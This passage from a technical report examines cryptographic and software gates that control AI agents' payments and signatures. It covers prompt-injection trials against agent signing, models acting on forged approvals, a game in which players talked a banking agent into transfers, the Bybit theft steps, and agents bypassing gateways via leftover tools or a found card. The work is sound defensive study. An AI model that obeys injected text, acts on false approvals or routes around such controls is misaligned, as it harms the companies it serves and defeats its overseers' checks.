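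A prover can show that a hidden number is in range by committing to each of its binary digits separately and proving that each is 0 or 1 without revealing which. Gopalakrishna's version took 749 milliseconds and produced 28.3 kilobytes of data. Bulletproofs, a more compact method, took 6.2 milliseconds and produced 608 bytes for the same range.

More complicated rules also have to become arithmetic before anyone can prove them. Gabbay (2026), in *Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI*, describes a translation in which 0 means true and any positive number means false. "Equals" becomes a squared difference, "and" becomes addition, and "or" becomes multiplication. For example, the rule "the amount *a* is 250,000 and the payee *p* is supplier 17 or supplier 42" becomes

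(*a* − 250000)² + (*p* − 17)² × (*p* − 42)²

For a payment of the right amount to supplier 17, the result is 0. If the payee is supplier 20, the result is 3² × 22² = 4,356, so the rule is false. A proof system can show that the result is 0 while keeping *a* and *p* hidden. Gabbay cautions that the proof doesn't show the rule was the right one to adopt.

Two further proposals report their overhead. *Cryptographically verifiable authorization for autonomous AI agents* (Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández, 2026) describes a proof that a particular agent's plan and private attributes satisfy a fixed policy. *Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (2026) describes a proof that an agent's output closely matches a replay of the same task. An auditor can check this proof without seeing the output or the replay.

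| Proposal | What the proof covers | Time to prove | Time to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gopalakrishna | A hidden number is within a limit | 6.2 ms | 1.0 ms |
| Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández | An agent's plan satisfies a policy | 352 ms | 309 ms |
| *Governing Dynamic Capabilities* | An output matches a replay | 174–750 ms | 1.3 ms |

These figures come from different machines and from proofs of different statements, and the 352 and 309 milliseconds include the time to start a program from the command line. All of them are acceptable for a $250,000 payment. Proving that a language model computed its output correctly takes far longer. *Governing Dynamic Capabilities* gives about 120 seconds for a model with 7 billion parameters, and Gopalakrishna cites about 15 minutes for one with 13 billion. Such a proof would show only that the output came from the model's own calculation, and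 the output could still be a bad decision.

The systems of Gopalakrishna and of Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández are verification gates, in which a gateway in front of the action checks the proof and then allows or denies the request. Gopalakrishna notes that the gateway protects nothing if the agent can reach the action by another route. To build a missing-secret gate, a company could give shares of a key to several holders whose devices each check the proof before responding.

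The action carried out may also differ from the one a valid proof covers. Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández show that their proof covers the request the agent committed to, but not whatever the software executes afterwards. Circumstances may also change between the proof and the execution. The receiving system should therefore compute the digest of the request it is about to carry out and compare it with the one in the proof. It must also remember which proofs it has accepted, so that they can't be reused. Their prototype leaves the check for reuse to the gateway, so an intruder there could accept an old proof again.

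Some proof systems need a one-time setup that uses secret random values. Anyone who keeps those values can forge proofs, so somebody must destroy them. Groth16, the system in the prototype by Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández, needs this setup, but Bulletproofs does not.

Zero-knowledge proofs add little to the supplier's payment. The bank has to know the amount and the account number to make the transfer, so it can compare them with the company's limits itself. The technique is more useful when the verifier doesn't need the data, as in Gopalakrishna's case, where the risk department needs only a yes or no about a client's order.

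### Encryption that a proof can open

In 2013 Garg, Gentry, Sahai and Waters introduced witness encryption, which needs no gateway or key holder. The sender encrypts a message to a statement, such as "this puzzle has a solution". Anyone with a witness, which is data that proves the statement, can decrypt the message. If the statement is false, no witness exists and the ciphertext reveals nothing.

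Basic witness encryption guarantees secrecy only when the statement is false. Suppose the vendor encrypts a software release to the statement "there is a valid signature by the release manager on this digest". Her private key determines a valid signature whether or not she ever computes it, so the statement is true from the start and the guarantee doesn't apply. The vendor needs *extractable* witness encryption, in which anyone able to decrypt must also be able to produce the signature. This is a much stronger assumption, and cryptographers have found reasons to doubt that any scheme can satisfy it for every kind of statement.

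General witness encryption also relies on newer and less tested mathematics than ordinary encryption, and it is far too slow to use in a product. But witness encryption works well for a few narrow kinds of statement. Timelock encryption is in effect one of these special cases, where the witness is the network's signature on a round number.

A one-time program can be run only once, on an input its holder chooses. Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum proposed the idea in 2008. The finance officer could give her agent a one-time program that signs a single payment of up to $300,000. The agent would choose the payment, but it could not get a second signature even with full control of its own computer.

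Software alone can't do this, because the agent could copy the program before running it. The design therefore needs a simple device called a one-time memory. It stores two values, hands over whichever one the user asks for, and destroys the other.

The program's maker scrambles it so that running it requires one key for each binary digit of the input, with different keys for 0 and 1. Each pair of keys goes into its own one-time memory. To run the program on 1011, the user takes the "1" key from the first memory, the "0" key from the second, and the "1" keys from the third and fourth. To try 1010 afterwards, the user would need the "0" key from the fourth memory, which was erased when the "1" key was taken.

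A 100-byte payment record has 800 bits, so it needs 800 of these memories. The scrambling relies on well-understood cryptography, but one-time memories are not a standard commercial component. A company would have to imitate them with an HSM or a TEE and a counter, which brings back the assumptions about manufacturers, physical access and rollback.

### A valid proof about false data

The trading agent's proof shows only that the committed number is within the limit. If the real order is for $12.5 million, a dishonest agent can commit to $7.35 million and produce a valid proof. Gopalakrishna calls this the source-integrity gap. Of the five similar systems Gopalakrishna compares with the new one, four don't address the gap and the fifth depends on a trusted recorder.

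The system that stores the orders can sign the commitment, or it can generate the proof itself so that the agent never handles the number. Gopalakrishna also proposes having an enclave read the number and linking the enclave's attestation to the proof. The attestation document includes a digest of the commitment, the rule, the order's reference and a one-time number from the gateway. The proof depends on a digest of the attestation document, so replacing either one invalidates the other.

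Gopalakrishna tested this only with a mock attestation authority whose root secret anyone can work out, so the tests show that the protocol runs but not that it is secure on real hardware. The attestation also identifies only the program, not the data it received. A Nitro enclave has no network connection of its own and gets everything through the host server, which could supply a false order. To prevent this, the enclave needs a connection to the order system, encrypted so that the host can't read or alter the data, and the measured program must include the means to recognise the real order system. Gopalakrishna specifies this connection but has not measured it.

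Even then, the original record may be wrong. If a clerk has entered an attacker's account number from a forged invoice, the enclave will read that number accurately, the proof will be valid, and the bank will pay the attacker. No later cryptographic step can correct the entry, so someone has to phone the supplier on a number the company already had and confirm the account.

Some conditions are also hard to express as arithmetic, such as Gopalakrishna's example of whether a message is appropriate for a client. A company could have an AI model judge such questions inside a TEE. Stephenson and colleagues similarly have agents negotiate inside a TEE, and they cap the buyer's budget because they expect the agents to make mistakes. Attestation would show that the approved model made the judgement, but the text it judged could still contain a prompt injection.

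### A condition that nobody can change

An owner who can rewrite a sealed condition can also get around it. Suzuki (2026), in *Internalising the Identity Primitive*, describes an experiment in which the owner gives up that power. The agent is a small neural network whose 416 weights come from its private key. It runs on an ordinary computer, but programs on the Solana blockchain's test network accept each step only with a signature from that key and a proof that the agent used its original weights. The agent ran for 2.36 days without a rejected step.

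Whoever deploys a Solana program normally keeps an upgrade authority, the power to replace its code. On 2 August 2026 Suzuki irreversibly set this authority to "none" for all the current programs. Nobody can now weaken the checks, not even Suzuki or someone who steals his keys or pressures him.

Nobody can repair the programs either, and Suzuki's paper, dated the following day, lists problems that only new code would fix:

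- In an extension that gives the agent a budget, a stranger who copies the agent's registration proof can register it first with the wrong data source, which blocks the real registration. Requiring the agent's signature would prevent this.
- The agent's signature on a step doesn't specify which program the step is for, so someone could replay its first step in a second program. Suzuki considers the harm minor and the fix cheap.
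- There is no way to replace a stolen private key, which sits unencrypted on one computer. A thief would have the agent's full authority for as long as the programs run.
- The agent's account has no withdrawal function. A thief can't empty it, and the owner can't recover the balance.

The money on the test network is worthless, so these problems cost nobody anything. But if a company similarly froze the program that holds its supplier funds, and the program accepted only the finance officer's key, losing that key could make the money permanently unrecoverable.

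Suzuki can still stop the agent by switching off its computer, and could deploy corrected programs and register a new agent there. This division of powers is useful to a company that wants to control an agent, because stopping the agent is easy and loosening its rules is impossible. But most companies will need to change the rules eventually, if only because staff leave and programs have bugs. They can require a minimum number of approvals and a waiting period for any change. Anyone who can change a rule can authorise whatever it covers, so changing it should require at least as many people as the largest payment does.

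## What the approver sees, and whether it matches the action

When releasing a secret or making a payment requires a person's signature, whether she authorized the action depends on what she believed she was signing. Cryptography can stop anyone from changing the action after she approves it, but it does much less to protect her from a screen that shows one action while her device signs another.

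### Tying an approval to one payment

The company and the bank first have to agree on one exact way to write a payment record. For the supplier's invoice, the record might look like this:

```json
{
  "action": "create_payment",
  "destination": "example-bank/outgoing",
  "payee": "Example Supplier Ltd",
  "account": "00-1234-5678",
  "amount": "250000.00",
  "currency": "USD",
  "invoice": "INV-2207",
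  "policy": "payments-14",
  "expires": "2026-10-09T17:00:00Z",
  "number": "000184213"
}
```

The format must fix the order of the fields, the spacing and where each value ends. If software just joined the values, a payment of 25000 to account 012345 and a payment of 250000 to account 12345 would both become 25000012345, and one signature would authorise either.

The approval then works in four steps:

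1. The officer's device computes the digest of the record and signs it after she enters her PIN.
2. Just before moving the money, the bank writes the record again from the values it is about to use and computes the digest itself. It doesn't rely on a digest that the agent supplies.
3. The bank verifies her signature against the new digest and checks the destination, the expiry time and the policy version.
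4. The bank marks the one-time number as used and creates the transfer in a single database operation, so two copies that arrive together can't both succeed.

The IETF's *EP Authorization Receipts* (2026), another individual Internet-Draft, describes a similar approval. The approver's device verifies her identity and signs the exact action, producing a receipt that others can check without relying on the operator's or the agent's systems.

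Several things could go wrong after the officer signs on Tuesday:

| Event after signing | What the bank finds | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The agent changes the account number | The digest differs, so the signature is invalid | Refused |
| A network fault makes the agent send the record twice | The number is already used | Second copy refused |
| An attacker sends the record to the company's other bank | The destination is wrong | Refused |
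| The company lowers its payment limit to $200,000 | The signature is valid, but the policy version is old | Refused, if the bank compares versions |

The policy change is the hardest to handle. The bank can compare policy versions only if the company tells it which one is current, and even a spelling correction would then cancel every pending approval. The bank could instead recheck each payment against the current rules, but it would need a copy of them. An expiry time doesn't solve the problem either, because, as Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Who Speaks, Who Authorizes, Who Acts?*, it tests the age of an approval and not whether the facts behind it are still true. For example, the supplier might have cancelled the invoice an hour after the officer signed.

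A 2025 software flaw called MCPoison shows the danger of tying approval to a name instead of a digest. A code editor asked its user to approve a tool server's configuration once and then trusted any configuration with that name. An attacker could therefore insert a malicious command after approval, as Sambrook and Sovio (2026) explain in *Hardware Keystores for AI Agent Signing Workflows*.

None of this helps if the record already contained a wrong account number, taken from a forged invoice, when the officer signed it.

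### Standing permission and fresh approval

A finance officer can't reasonably sign every $40 payment, so the company may want to give the agent standing permission for small payments and still require fresh approval for large ones. *Agent Authenticator* (Ganesan, November 2026) proposes a way to do both. The design adapts passkeys, the key pairs that many people use to sign in to websites. A phone or laptop holds the private key and uses it only after the user confirms with something such as a fingerprint or PIN.

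In Ganesan's design, a separate program called the authenticator controls the agent's keys, which stay in secure hardware. A person uses her passkey to sign a *mandate*, a statement of what the agent may do. The mandate specifies:

- the agent's key and how well the hardware must protect it
- the services the agent may use and the actions it may take there
- the actions that need fresh approval
- whether the agent may pass some of its authority to another agent
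- an expiry date

The authenticator signs each request the agent makes and includes two flags. "mb" means the request is within the mandate, and "ha" means a human approved this specific action. Suppose the officer's mandate lets the agent pay registered suppliers but requires fresh approval above $500. A $40 payment needs only "mb", but the $250,000 payment needs both. A request with "ha" must also carry the officer's own signature on the digest of that request, so an attacker can't fake approval just by setting the flag.

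The service that receives the request first checks that the agent's key is registered and not revoked, that the request names the service's own address, and that the one-time challenge in the request has not been used before. It then verifies the signature and a counter that must rise with every request. If the counter has not risen, someone may have cloned the key, so the service revokes it. Finally, the service checks the mandate, the level of hardware protection and, where the mandate requires it, the human approval. If every check passes, the service issues a short-lived access token that works only with the agent's key. The service should limit that token to the approved action, or the agent could use it for a different action before it expires.

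A limit on each payment does not limit the total. An agent that may pay up to $500 without asking could lose $250,000 in 500 payments. The mandate therefore also needs a limit on the total, and somebody has to keep track of how much has been spent. This is harder when the agent passes its authority to other agents. Ganesan requires that a second agent's mandate never be wider than the first agent's. But if the first agent has a $10,000 total limit and gives two others the same limit, the three could spend $30,000 unless the bank counts their payments together.

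The IETF's *Agent Authorization Envelope* (2026), also an individual draft, covers mandates that a receiving system can verify without contacting the issuer, which is convenient when the issuer is offline. The mandates include value caps, lists of allowed actions and expiry times. But a bank that never contacts the company that issued a mandate won't learn if the company withdraws it early, so such mandates should expire quickly.

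Ganesan has not built the system, and the security analysis is informal. The design also relies on ordinary passkeys, which sign a digest without showing what it stands for. Other software has to display the payment, and if an attacker controls that software, the officer can approve a payment she never saw. The FIDO Alliance (2026), an industry body that develops passkey standards, announced a working group on agent authentication in April, so a standard may eventually address some of this.

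### The Bybit theft

In February 2025, signers at the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit approved what looked like a routine internal transfer, but their approval gave attackers control of the wallet. *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack* (Rivas, Santos and Sanz, 2025) puts the loss at more than $1.4 billion, including 401,347 ether, and calls the hack the largest cryptocurrency theft ever recorded. The FBI's *North Korea Responsible for $1.5 Billion Bybit Hack* (2025) puts the loss at about $1.5 billion.

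Bybit kept the money in a cold wallet, whose signing keys stay offline, and a smart contract released it only with at least three signatures. The signers prepared transfers and collected signatures through a web application called Safe{Wallet}.

The attackers targeted the web application. Its maker said in a statement, quoted in The Hacker News' *Hackers Stole $1.5 Billion in Bybit Heist* (2025), that they compromised a developer's laptop and hijacked login sessions for the company's Amazon cloud account. According to a preliminary forensic report quoted by The Daily Hodl (2025), someone replaced a script on the Safe{Wallet} site at 15:29 UTC on 19 February. The new script worked normally for other customers and activated only on Bybit's next transaction, almost 47 hours later.

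When a Bybit signer opened that transaction, the script did the following:

1. It saved a copy of the transfer the signer intended to make.
2. It replaced the recipient, the instructions, the type of operation and two other fields.
3. It sent the altered version to the signer's wallet for signature.
4. It put the original transfer back and attached the new signature to it.

The altered version looked like a transfer of zero tokens. But its operation type was "delegatecall", which runs another contract's code as though it were part of the wallet. The attackers had written a contract whose "transfer" function moved no tokens and instead overwrote the wallet's stored address for its own program. The wallet then ran the attackers' program, and they withdrew the money. Sikder (2025) reports in *Bybit $1.4 Billion Breach Linked to Safe Wallet Vulnerability, Investigation Finds* that the malicious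 script disappeared from the site two minutes after the attack.

Rivas and colleagues assume from the script that the web page showed the signers the intended transfer. Some wallet models would have listed the altered fields, with an unfamiliar address, a long string of code and an operation type of 1 instead of 0. Others would have asked the signer to approve data she couldn't read, which is called blind signing. An analyst quoted in Communications of the ACM's *Behind the Bybit Crypto Theft* says that the signers approved without verifying the full details on the hardware device.

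Bybit had made a genuine token transfer with the same operation type on 14 January, so even a signer who noticed the 1 might have thought it normal. It would therefore be unfair to blame carelessness alone.

The attackers didn't need to steal a signing key or forge a signature. The smart contract correctly verified that the signatures matched the transaction. The approval was tied to one exact action, as it should be, but the signers had a different action in mind. Requiring three signers didn't help because they all relied on the same web page.

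Safe{Wallet}'s server apparently accepted the original transfer with a signature on a different transaction. It could have caught the mismatch by recomputing the transfer's digest, a check its developers added after the theft. That check wouldn't have stopped a slightly different attack, though. Rivas and colleagues note that attackers who controlled the script could also have changed what the page displayed, which would have let them store the altered transaction and hide it from the signers.

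### When an AI agent asks for the signature

Sambrook and Sovio studied a related problem, in which an AI agent can ask a hardware device to sign documents. Like any HSM that signs for an authorised caller, the device will sign a request even if it comes from an instruction hidden in something the agent read.

Sambrook and Sovio planted such instructions and ran 144 trials without their defenses, using three models that tend to follow injected text. The attacks succeeded in 26 trials (18.1%). With all the defenses on, no attack succeeded in another 144 trials. They left a fourth model out of the total because it followed the instructions in only 1 of 48 trials, and its own resistance would have made the defenses hard to assess.

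The 18.1% combines two kinds of attack. In 108 of the baseline trials, the attacker wanted a signature on the wrong document, and 18 attempts succeeded even though the agent could use the key only through the keystore. In the other 36, the attacker wanted the key itself. The baseline for these trials kept the key in an ordinary file, and 8 attempts succeeded. A hardware keystore leaves no such file to read, but it doesn't prevent an attacker from getting the wrong document signed.

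To guard against wrong signatures, the operator computes the digest of the document she wants signed and registers it through a channel the agent can't use, before the agent reads anything. When the agent asks for a signature, a program in front of the signing hardware compares the registered digest with the digest of the document the agent submitted, and refuses the request if they differ. The result doesn't depend on which model the agent uses or how persuasive the planted text is.

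This comparison is still a software check. Sambrook and Sovio warn that ordinary developer tools can connect directly to the same device and skip all the checks. They recommend using separate keys for people and agents and keeping the direct connection off any machine the agent can reach.

An operator can't commit to a document that doesn't exist yet, such as a software fix the agent still has to write. Sambrook and Sovio tried two other defenses for these cases. One sends the request to a person, and the other has a second AI model judge it. The attacks in the last three rows of the table came from false instructions in a tool's description.

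| Defense | Successful attacks without it | Successful attacks with it | Reason for the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digest committed in advance | 18 of 108 | 0 of 108 | The digests differed |
| Request sent to a person | 56 of 60 | 0 of 60 | Nobody answered, and the request timed out |
| AI judge, unrelated file name | 54 of 60 | 0 of 60 | The judge noticed the wrong name |
| AI judge, plausible file name | 45 of 60 | 44 of 60 | The judge approved every request |

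The second row shows that the software reliably asked for approval, but no person made a decision in these trials. In the matching test, the test program automatically approved the harmless requests. The experiment therefore provides no evidence about whether a person could have told harmful requests from harmless ones.

The AI judge saw the file's name and size and part of its digest, but not its contents. It stopped an attacker who replaced "contract.txt" with "appendix_b.txt". When the attacker chose "contract_v2_final_approved.txt" instead, the judge failed to stop the attack. A person who approves requests by their titles could easily make the same mistake.

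Sambrook and Sovio suggest that the same principle would work for payments, with the operator committing to an amount and a recipient before the agent reads an invoice. This would suit the $250,000 payment well, because the company already has the supplier's account number in its records and could take a maximum amount from the purchase order. A forged invoice could still mislead the agent, but the bank would refuse to pay any other account. When an unexpected bill comes from a new supplier, the company has nothing to commit to beforehand, so a person has to investigate it.

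### The authority cut

Zhu and colleagues ask how many signers an attacker must control to get a false claim approved. Their example is a $100 expense claim that nobody has really approved. If one signature is enough, one dishonest or compromised signer can produce a valid approval, whereas a 2-of-3 rule requires two such signers.

They call this number the *authority cut*. For an action *x*, let *Q<sub>x</sub>* be the list of groups whose members can jointly authorise it. The authority cut is the size of the smallest group on the list:

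*κ*(*x*) = min { |*Q*| : *Q* is in *Q<sub>x</sub>* }

Because only the smallest group counts, one exception can undo a strict rule. If the company requires three signatures for large payments but lets the chief executive approve alone in an emergency, the authority cut is one, even if she never uses that power.

The number is meaningful only if each signer controls her own credential, nobody can forge or share one, and honest signers never sign a false claim without support for it. The system that checks the approval has no independent way to verify the claim.

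The first of these assumptions failed in the Ronin theft, because five of the nine signatures were available from one company's systems. The second failed at Bybit, even though the signers weren't dishonest. The wallet's authority cut was at least three, but the attackers corrupted no signers and only had to control one website. A company that calculates its authority cut should also look for any single screen, server or supplier that all its signers rely on.

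Zhu and colleagues also tested how AI models respond to a false claim with an invalid approval. In these synthetic tasks, Nemotron 3 Super requested the protected action in 52.1% of trials, Llama 4 Maverick in 54.2%, GPT-5.4 in 0.8%, and Claude Sonnet 5 in none. A gate in front of the action checked every approval and blocked all of the requests.

The gate scored perfectly because it is designed to reject every invalid approval and the tests offered no way around it. The models' results are more informative because they show that some models will act on an approval they should reject, so a company shouldn't rely on the agent to check its own authority. A model may notice an old date in the text of an approval, but it can't detect a forged signature from a description of one. After each of the 257 refusals, the researchers showed the model the true record, and it chose a safe next step every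 time.

In a separate test, the gate let through every false claim that had enough compromised signers and none that had fewer. As with a valid proof about false data, the gate could not detect that the claim was wrong. The test used only Llama because the other models tried in the pilot failed the behavioural entry checks.

Credentials can also make a false claim more convincing. In an earlier experiment by the same team, an authenticated delegation of authority made Claude and Nemotron 33 to 42 percentage points more likely to act on a false claim. It made them more likely to act on a true claim by a similar amount, so it didn't help them tell true claims from false ones.

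### Approval fatigue

The agent writes the request, and the officer has to decide on it with whatever information arrives. Emerson (2026), in *User-Mediated Credential Delivery*, objects that people in this position judge a request they didn't frame, under time pressure and perhaps without understanding the context. A compromised agent can word the request to win approval.

A high volume of requests makes this worse. Suppose the agent sends the officer 200 requests a day and each takes two minutes to check against the supplier's records. Checking them all would take six hours and 40 minutes, so she will probably spend only a few seconds on each. If one request in a thousand is wrong, she will see about one bad request a week, and she could be right 99.9% of the time by approving everything without reading it.

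A high approval rate doesn't prove that approvers are careless, because most requests may deserve approval. The company can measure an approver's attention better by occasionally inserting a fake request with a wrong account number and recording how often she refuses it. The bank knows to discard these fake requests.

An attacker also benefits from repeated attempts. If the officer catches a wrong account with probability *d*, and each attempt is independent, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds is

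1 − *d*<sup>*k*</sup>

Even if the approver catches 95% of an attacker's requests, the attacker has a 51% chance of getting at least one approved in 14 attempts. A refusal should therefore suspend the agent until someone has investigated, as a bank card locks after several wrong PINs.

Sambrook and Sovio list approval fatigue as a form of attack, because an attacker can raise the number of requests until people stop reading them. Their prototype doesn't limit how many requests reach a person. Ganesan's design requires approval only for the actions listed in the mandate and shows the person exactly what they are signing. Ganesan acknowledges that only user studies can establish whether people would review these prompts carefully.

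### Making approvals more reliable

The most direct way to reduce fatigue is to send fewer requests. Suppose 190 of the officer's 200 daily requests are small payments to registered suppliers that together come to about $8,000. A mandate with a daily limit of $10,000 could cover them, leaving ten requests that take her 20 minutes to check properly. The company then accepts that a compromised agent might misdirect up to $10,000 a day until someone notices. That seems a good trade if someone reviews the payments every day. Combining 40 payments into one request is a worse option, because the officer could easily miss one wrong account in a long list.

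The requests that remain should be readable. A fixed program should write the summary from the fields the officer will sign, because a summary written by the agent may be false. The program can also flag anything unusual, for instance that this supplier's last 14 payments went to a different account. To do this, it needs payment records that the agent can't edit.

The officer should read the summary on a device that doesn't depend on the agent or on the website that prepared the payment. Rivas and colleagues say that a hardware wallet with a readable display can help even when the signer's laptop is fully compromised. This works well for a bank payment, whose payee, account, amount and expiry time fit on a small screen, but poorly for a software release, which nobody can judge from its digest. The release manager would need a second team to build the same version independently and confirm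 that the digests match.

Long codes are hard to check even on a trustworthy screen, and people often compare only the beginning and end of a cryptocurrency address. If a signer checks the first four and last four characters, and each has 16 possible values, an attacker needs about 4.3 billion attempts to generate an address that looks right to her, which one ordinary computer can do. It is much safer to have the device check the full address against a list of approved recipients.

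Bybit's case also shows the limits of better displays. The wallet's message format could make its main fields readable, but not the instructions nested inside them. Rivas and colleagues argue that Bybit should have used a simpler smart contract that could only make transfers. This is the stronger remedy, because signers don't need to recognise a dangerous operation that the contract can't perform. A company could similarly let its agent pay only registered accounts, and make registering a new account a separate action that requires two approvals and a phone call to the supplier.

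Rivas and colleagues also suggest an internal service that checks each transaction against preset rules. Fatigue wouldn't affect its checks, and it could reasonably have rejected an unknown contract as the recipient. But Bybit's wallet accepted a transaction from anyone who had the required signatures, and the attackers submitted this one themselves. A service that only monitored the signers' requests might therefore have raised an alarm too late. To prevent the theft, it would have needed its own signing key and a smart contract that required its signature.

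## Comparison with software-only enforcement for AI agents

A service can check transactions against preset rules without a signing key. For example, a company can put an ordinary program between its agent and the bank to refuse any payment that isn't on a permitted list. This software-only enforcement costs little to run and answers in a fraction of a second, so cryptography is worth the extra trouble only where it stops something that good software would let through.

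The best software checks run on a separate machine that the agent can't log in to. They apply fixed rules instead of asking another AI model, so persuasive text in an invoice can't change the decision. They also block a request if the program crashes or has no rule for it.

### Two policy checks outside the model

Uchibeke (2026), in *Before the Tool Call*, describes a check of this kind called the Open Agent Passport. The passport is a signed file that lists what an agent may do and within what limits. A sample passport allows payments of up to $5,000 each. Before every tool call, the host program pauses and asks a policy service, which works through these steps:

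1. Refuse if the passport has expired or someone has suspended it.
2. Refuse if the passport doesn't list this kind of action.
3. Look up the rules for this kind of action, and refuse if there are none.
4. Refuse if the request breaks any rule, for example because the amount is over the limit.
5. Otherwise allow the request and sign a record of the decision.

Under the sample passport, the supplier's $250,000 payment would fail at step 4. The specification also lets the service send a request to a person, but the reference code doesn't do this yet.

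Uchibeke, who founded the company that develops and runs the reference version, tested it in a public game with a $5,000 prize. Players tried to talk an AI banking agent into making unauthorised transfers. By March 2026 the game had recorded 1,151 sessions and 4,437 decisions by the policy service. The easiest and hardest of its five levels used the same model but different policies.

| | Permissive policy | Restrictive policy |
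|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 788 | 879 |
| Decisions by the policy service | 586 | 1,911 |
| Successful manipulations | 588 (74.6%) | 0 |

Under the permissive policy, the model declined to request a transfer in 202 attempts, about a quarter of the total. The policy service allowed 581 of the 586 requests that reached it. The other seven successes occurred before the company had fully connected the service.

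The zero is less impressive than it looks, because Uchibeke describes the restrictive policy as giving the agent no capabilities and a limit of $0. Even an honest transfer would fail under that policy, so any working check would score zero. Elsewhere the paper describes the same policy as allowing transfers to listed recipients within set limits, which would make the result more informative, but it gives no figures for honest requests. The players also chose their own levels and mostly tried persuasion rather than technical attacks. The game is still good evidence that persuading the model doesn't get a request past a fixed rule.

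A decision took a median of 53 milliseconds over 1,000 requests, not counting the network trip between the agent and the service.

If a system's owner may run a command but a stranger may not, the check must depend on who sent the request as well as on the command. *aiAuthZ* (Kodathala, 2026) addresses this with a gateway on a separate machine. Each user's software authenticates her messages with a secret key that she shares with the gateway, and every tool call must refer to the latest verified message. The gateway then applies that user's permissions, regardless of any text in the model's context about who is in charge.

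Kodathala compared the full design with a version that checks actions but not users in nine scenarios from a published study of agent failures. The full design blocked all nine, and the reduced version blocked four. The reduced version imitates the Open Agent Passport's approach but doesn't run its code.

In another test, Kodathala tried eight attacks on 15 AI models. The 14 models that completed the full set refused between 38% and 100% of the attacks. With the gateway, no attack succeeded against any model. Kodathala accepts that a rule denying a tool will obviously block it, but values the result because the protection no longer depends on the choice of model.

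On the banking tasks of AgentDojo, a public benchmark that tests agents against planted instructions, the gateway's strict rules blocked all seven calls that would have helped the attacker. But they also blocked a legitimate payment to a new payee, and the share of ordinary tasks completed fell from 100% to 80%. Without the gateway, the attack had not succeeded against either of the two models tested, so in this test the company would have lost useful work for little gain.

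Kodathala states that an intruder who takes over the gateway's machine defeats the design, that an agent with other tools can bypass it, and that several permitted calls can together cause harm. The gateway also holds a copy of every user's key, so whoever controls it can forge any user's messages.

### Who can get past each arrangement

Suppose software, a verification gate and a missing-secret gate all enforce the same rule, that the finance officer must approve the supplier's $250,000 payment.

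- *Software check*: a policy server records her approval and then sends the payment with the company's bank credential.
- *Verification gate*: the bank checks her signature before it moves the money.
- *Missing-secret gate*: a separate device at the bank holds the key for outgoing transfers and uses it only when her signature accompanies the transfer.

The table shows whether an attacker can complete a payment that she hasn't knowingly approved.

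| What goes wrong | Software check | Verification gate | Missing-secret gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manipulated model | No | No | No |
| Compromised host | Only if the host holds the bank credential | No | No |
| Compromised policy server | Yes | No | No |
| Compromised receiving system | Yes | Yes | No |
| Deceived approver | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Second credential within reach | Yes | Only if the bank accepts it without her signature | Only if it gives access to the transfer key or to other money |

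*Manipulated model.* All three arrangements stop a manipulated model from making payments that the rule covers, because the model can only request them. If the company exempts payments under $500, a forged invoice for $400 could still be paid under any of the three.

The Open Agent Passport relies on the agent's host program to ask for a decision and obey it. An intruder who rewrites that program can make it stop asking, and Uchibeke lists an honest host program among the design's assumptions. The software check works much better if only the policy server holds the bank credential, as Kodathala recommends, because the intruder can then send requests but can't make a payment. The two cryptographic gates don't depend on who holds that credential because the host never holds the officer's key.

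With the software check, an intruder on the policy server can mark the payment as approved and use the bank credential. A company with a cryptographic gate may still use a policy server to screen requests, but an intruder there can't sign for the officer. This advantage disappears if the company gives the server a signing key and tells the bank to accept the server's signature as approval.

If the receiving system is compromised, a missing secret can still stop an action that a software check would not. An intruder on the bank's payment server can skip the signature check, but without the key in the separate device, they can't produce a transfer that another bank will accept.

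*Deceived approver.* If the officer approves a wrong account number, believing it is the supplier's, all three arrangements will make the payment. A false web page misled the Bybit signers, even though their keys worked correctly.

Suppose the agent finds a second credential, an old access token for the bank's previous payment interface. A payment made with that token bypasses the policy server. The verification gate stops the payment if the bank requires the officer's signature on both interfaces. The missing-secret gate stops it on any interface that uses the protected transfer key, but doesn't help if the token belongs to an administrator of the key device or to an account at another bank.

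### An unguarded route defeats either method

Saltzer and Schroeder (1975) set out the principle of complete mediation, which requires every access to a protected object to pass through the check that governs it. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) works out in detail what happens to an AI agent's controls when an access bypasses that check.

In the design by Ciliberto and colleagues, the agent must submit with each tool call a mathematical proof that the call keeps an agreed contract, such as a travel budget of €2,000. A program called the Airlock writes the statement to be proved, checks the agent's proof, and carries out the call only if the proof is correct. Checking a proof is easy even when finding it is hard, so the Airlock can leave the search to the agent without having to trust it. The researchers prove that, under seven assumptions, the contract holds at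 every moment for any agent, including a hostile one.

One assumption is that the agent can act only through the Airlock. Suppose the Airlock's ledger shows €900 of the travel budget as committed, and the agent spends €800 using a card number it found in an old file. The ledger still shows €900. The agent can then prove that another €900 booking would bring the recorded total to €1,800, and the Airlock accepts the proof because it is valid. The family has now spent €2,600. A signature on each booking wouldn't have helped either, because the card payment didn't go through the device that checks signatures.

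In Kodathala's tests with two agent programs, the model performed the sensitive action with the programs' built-in tools and never contacted the gateway. It could do this without attacking anything because those tools were still switched on.

An approved tool can also provide a route to an unauthorized action after a request passes the check. Kodathala cites postmark-mcp, a tool package for sending email, which had 15 clean releases before a later one added code to steal email. A tool like this normally needs a stored credential that can send any message to any address. A policy check in front of it would allow an ordinary request to email an approved customer, and the tool could then use that credential to send a copy elsewhere. The credential allowed more than the job required, and neither a stricter rule nor an officer's signature on the request would have changed that. A separate mail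 relay that held the credential and compared each outgoing message with the approved one could have blocked the copy, as long as the tool had no other way to reach the internet.

Kodathala suggests three ways to close such routes. A company can scan the agent's settings and refuse to start it if overlapping tools are enabled. The company can also put the agent on a network whose only exit is the gateway. Most effectively, it can keep all credentials on the gateway, so that a tool that bypasses the check cannot log in. This last measure uses the main idea of a missing-secret gate, but the secret is missing only from the agent's machine, and the receiving system can still act without it.

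Ciliberto and colleagues run the agent in a sandbox, an isolated environment whose only network route, if the contract allows one, is to the model provider. They point out that blocking every other route is sufficient but not necessary, since an agent can safely keep direct access to something like a hotel's public price list if nothing it does there could break the contract. Isolating the agent doesn't restrain anyone else. An employee with the same company card could also overspend the budget, so the Airlock would have to control the money as well as the agent.

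### Testing the "Governable AI" proof

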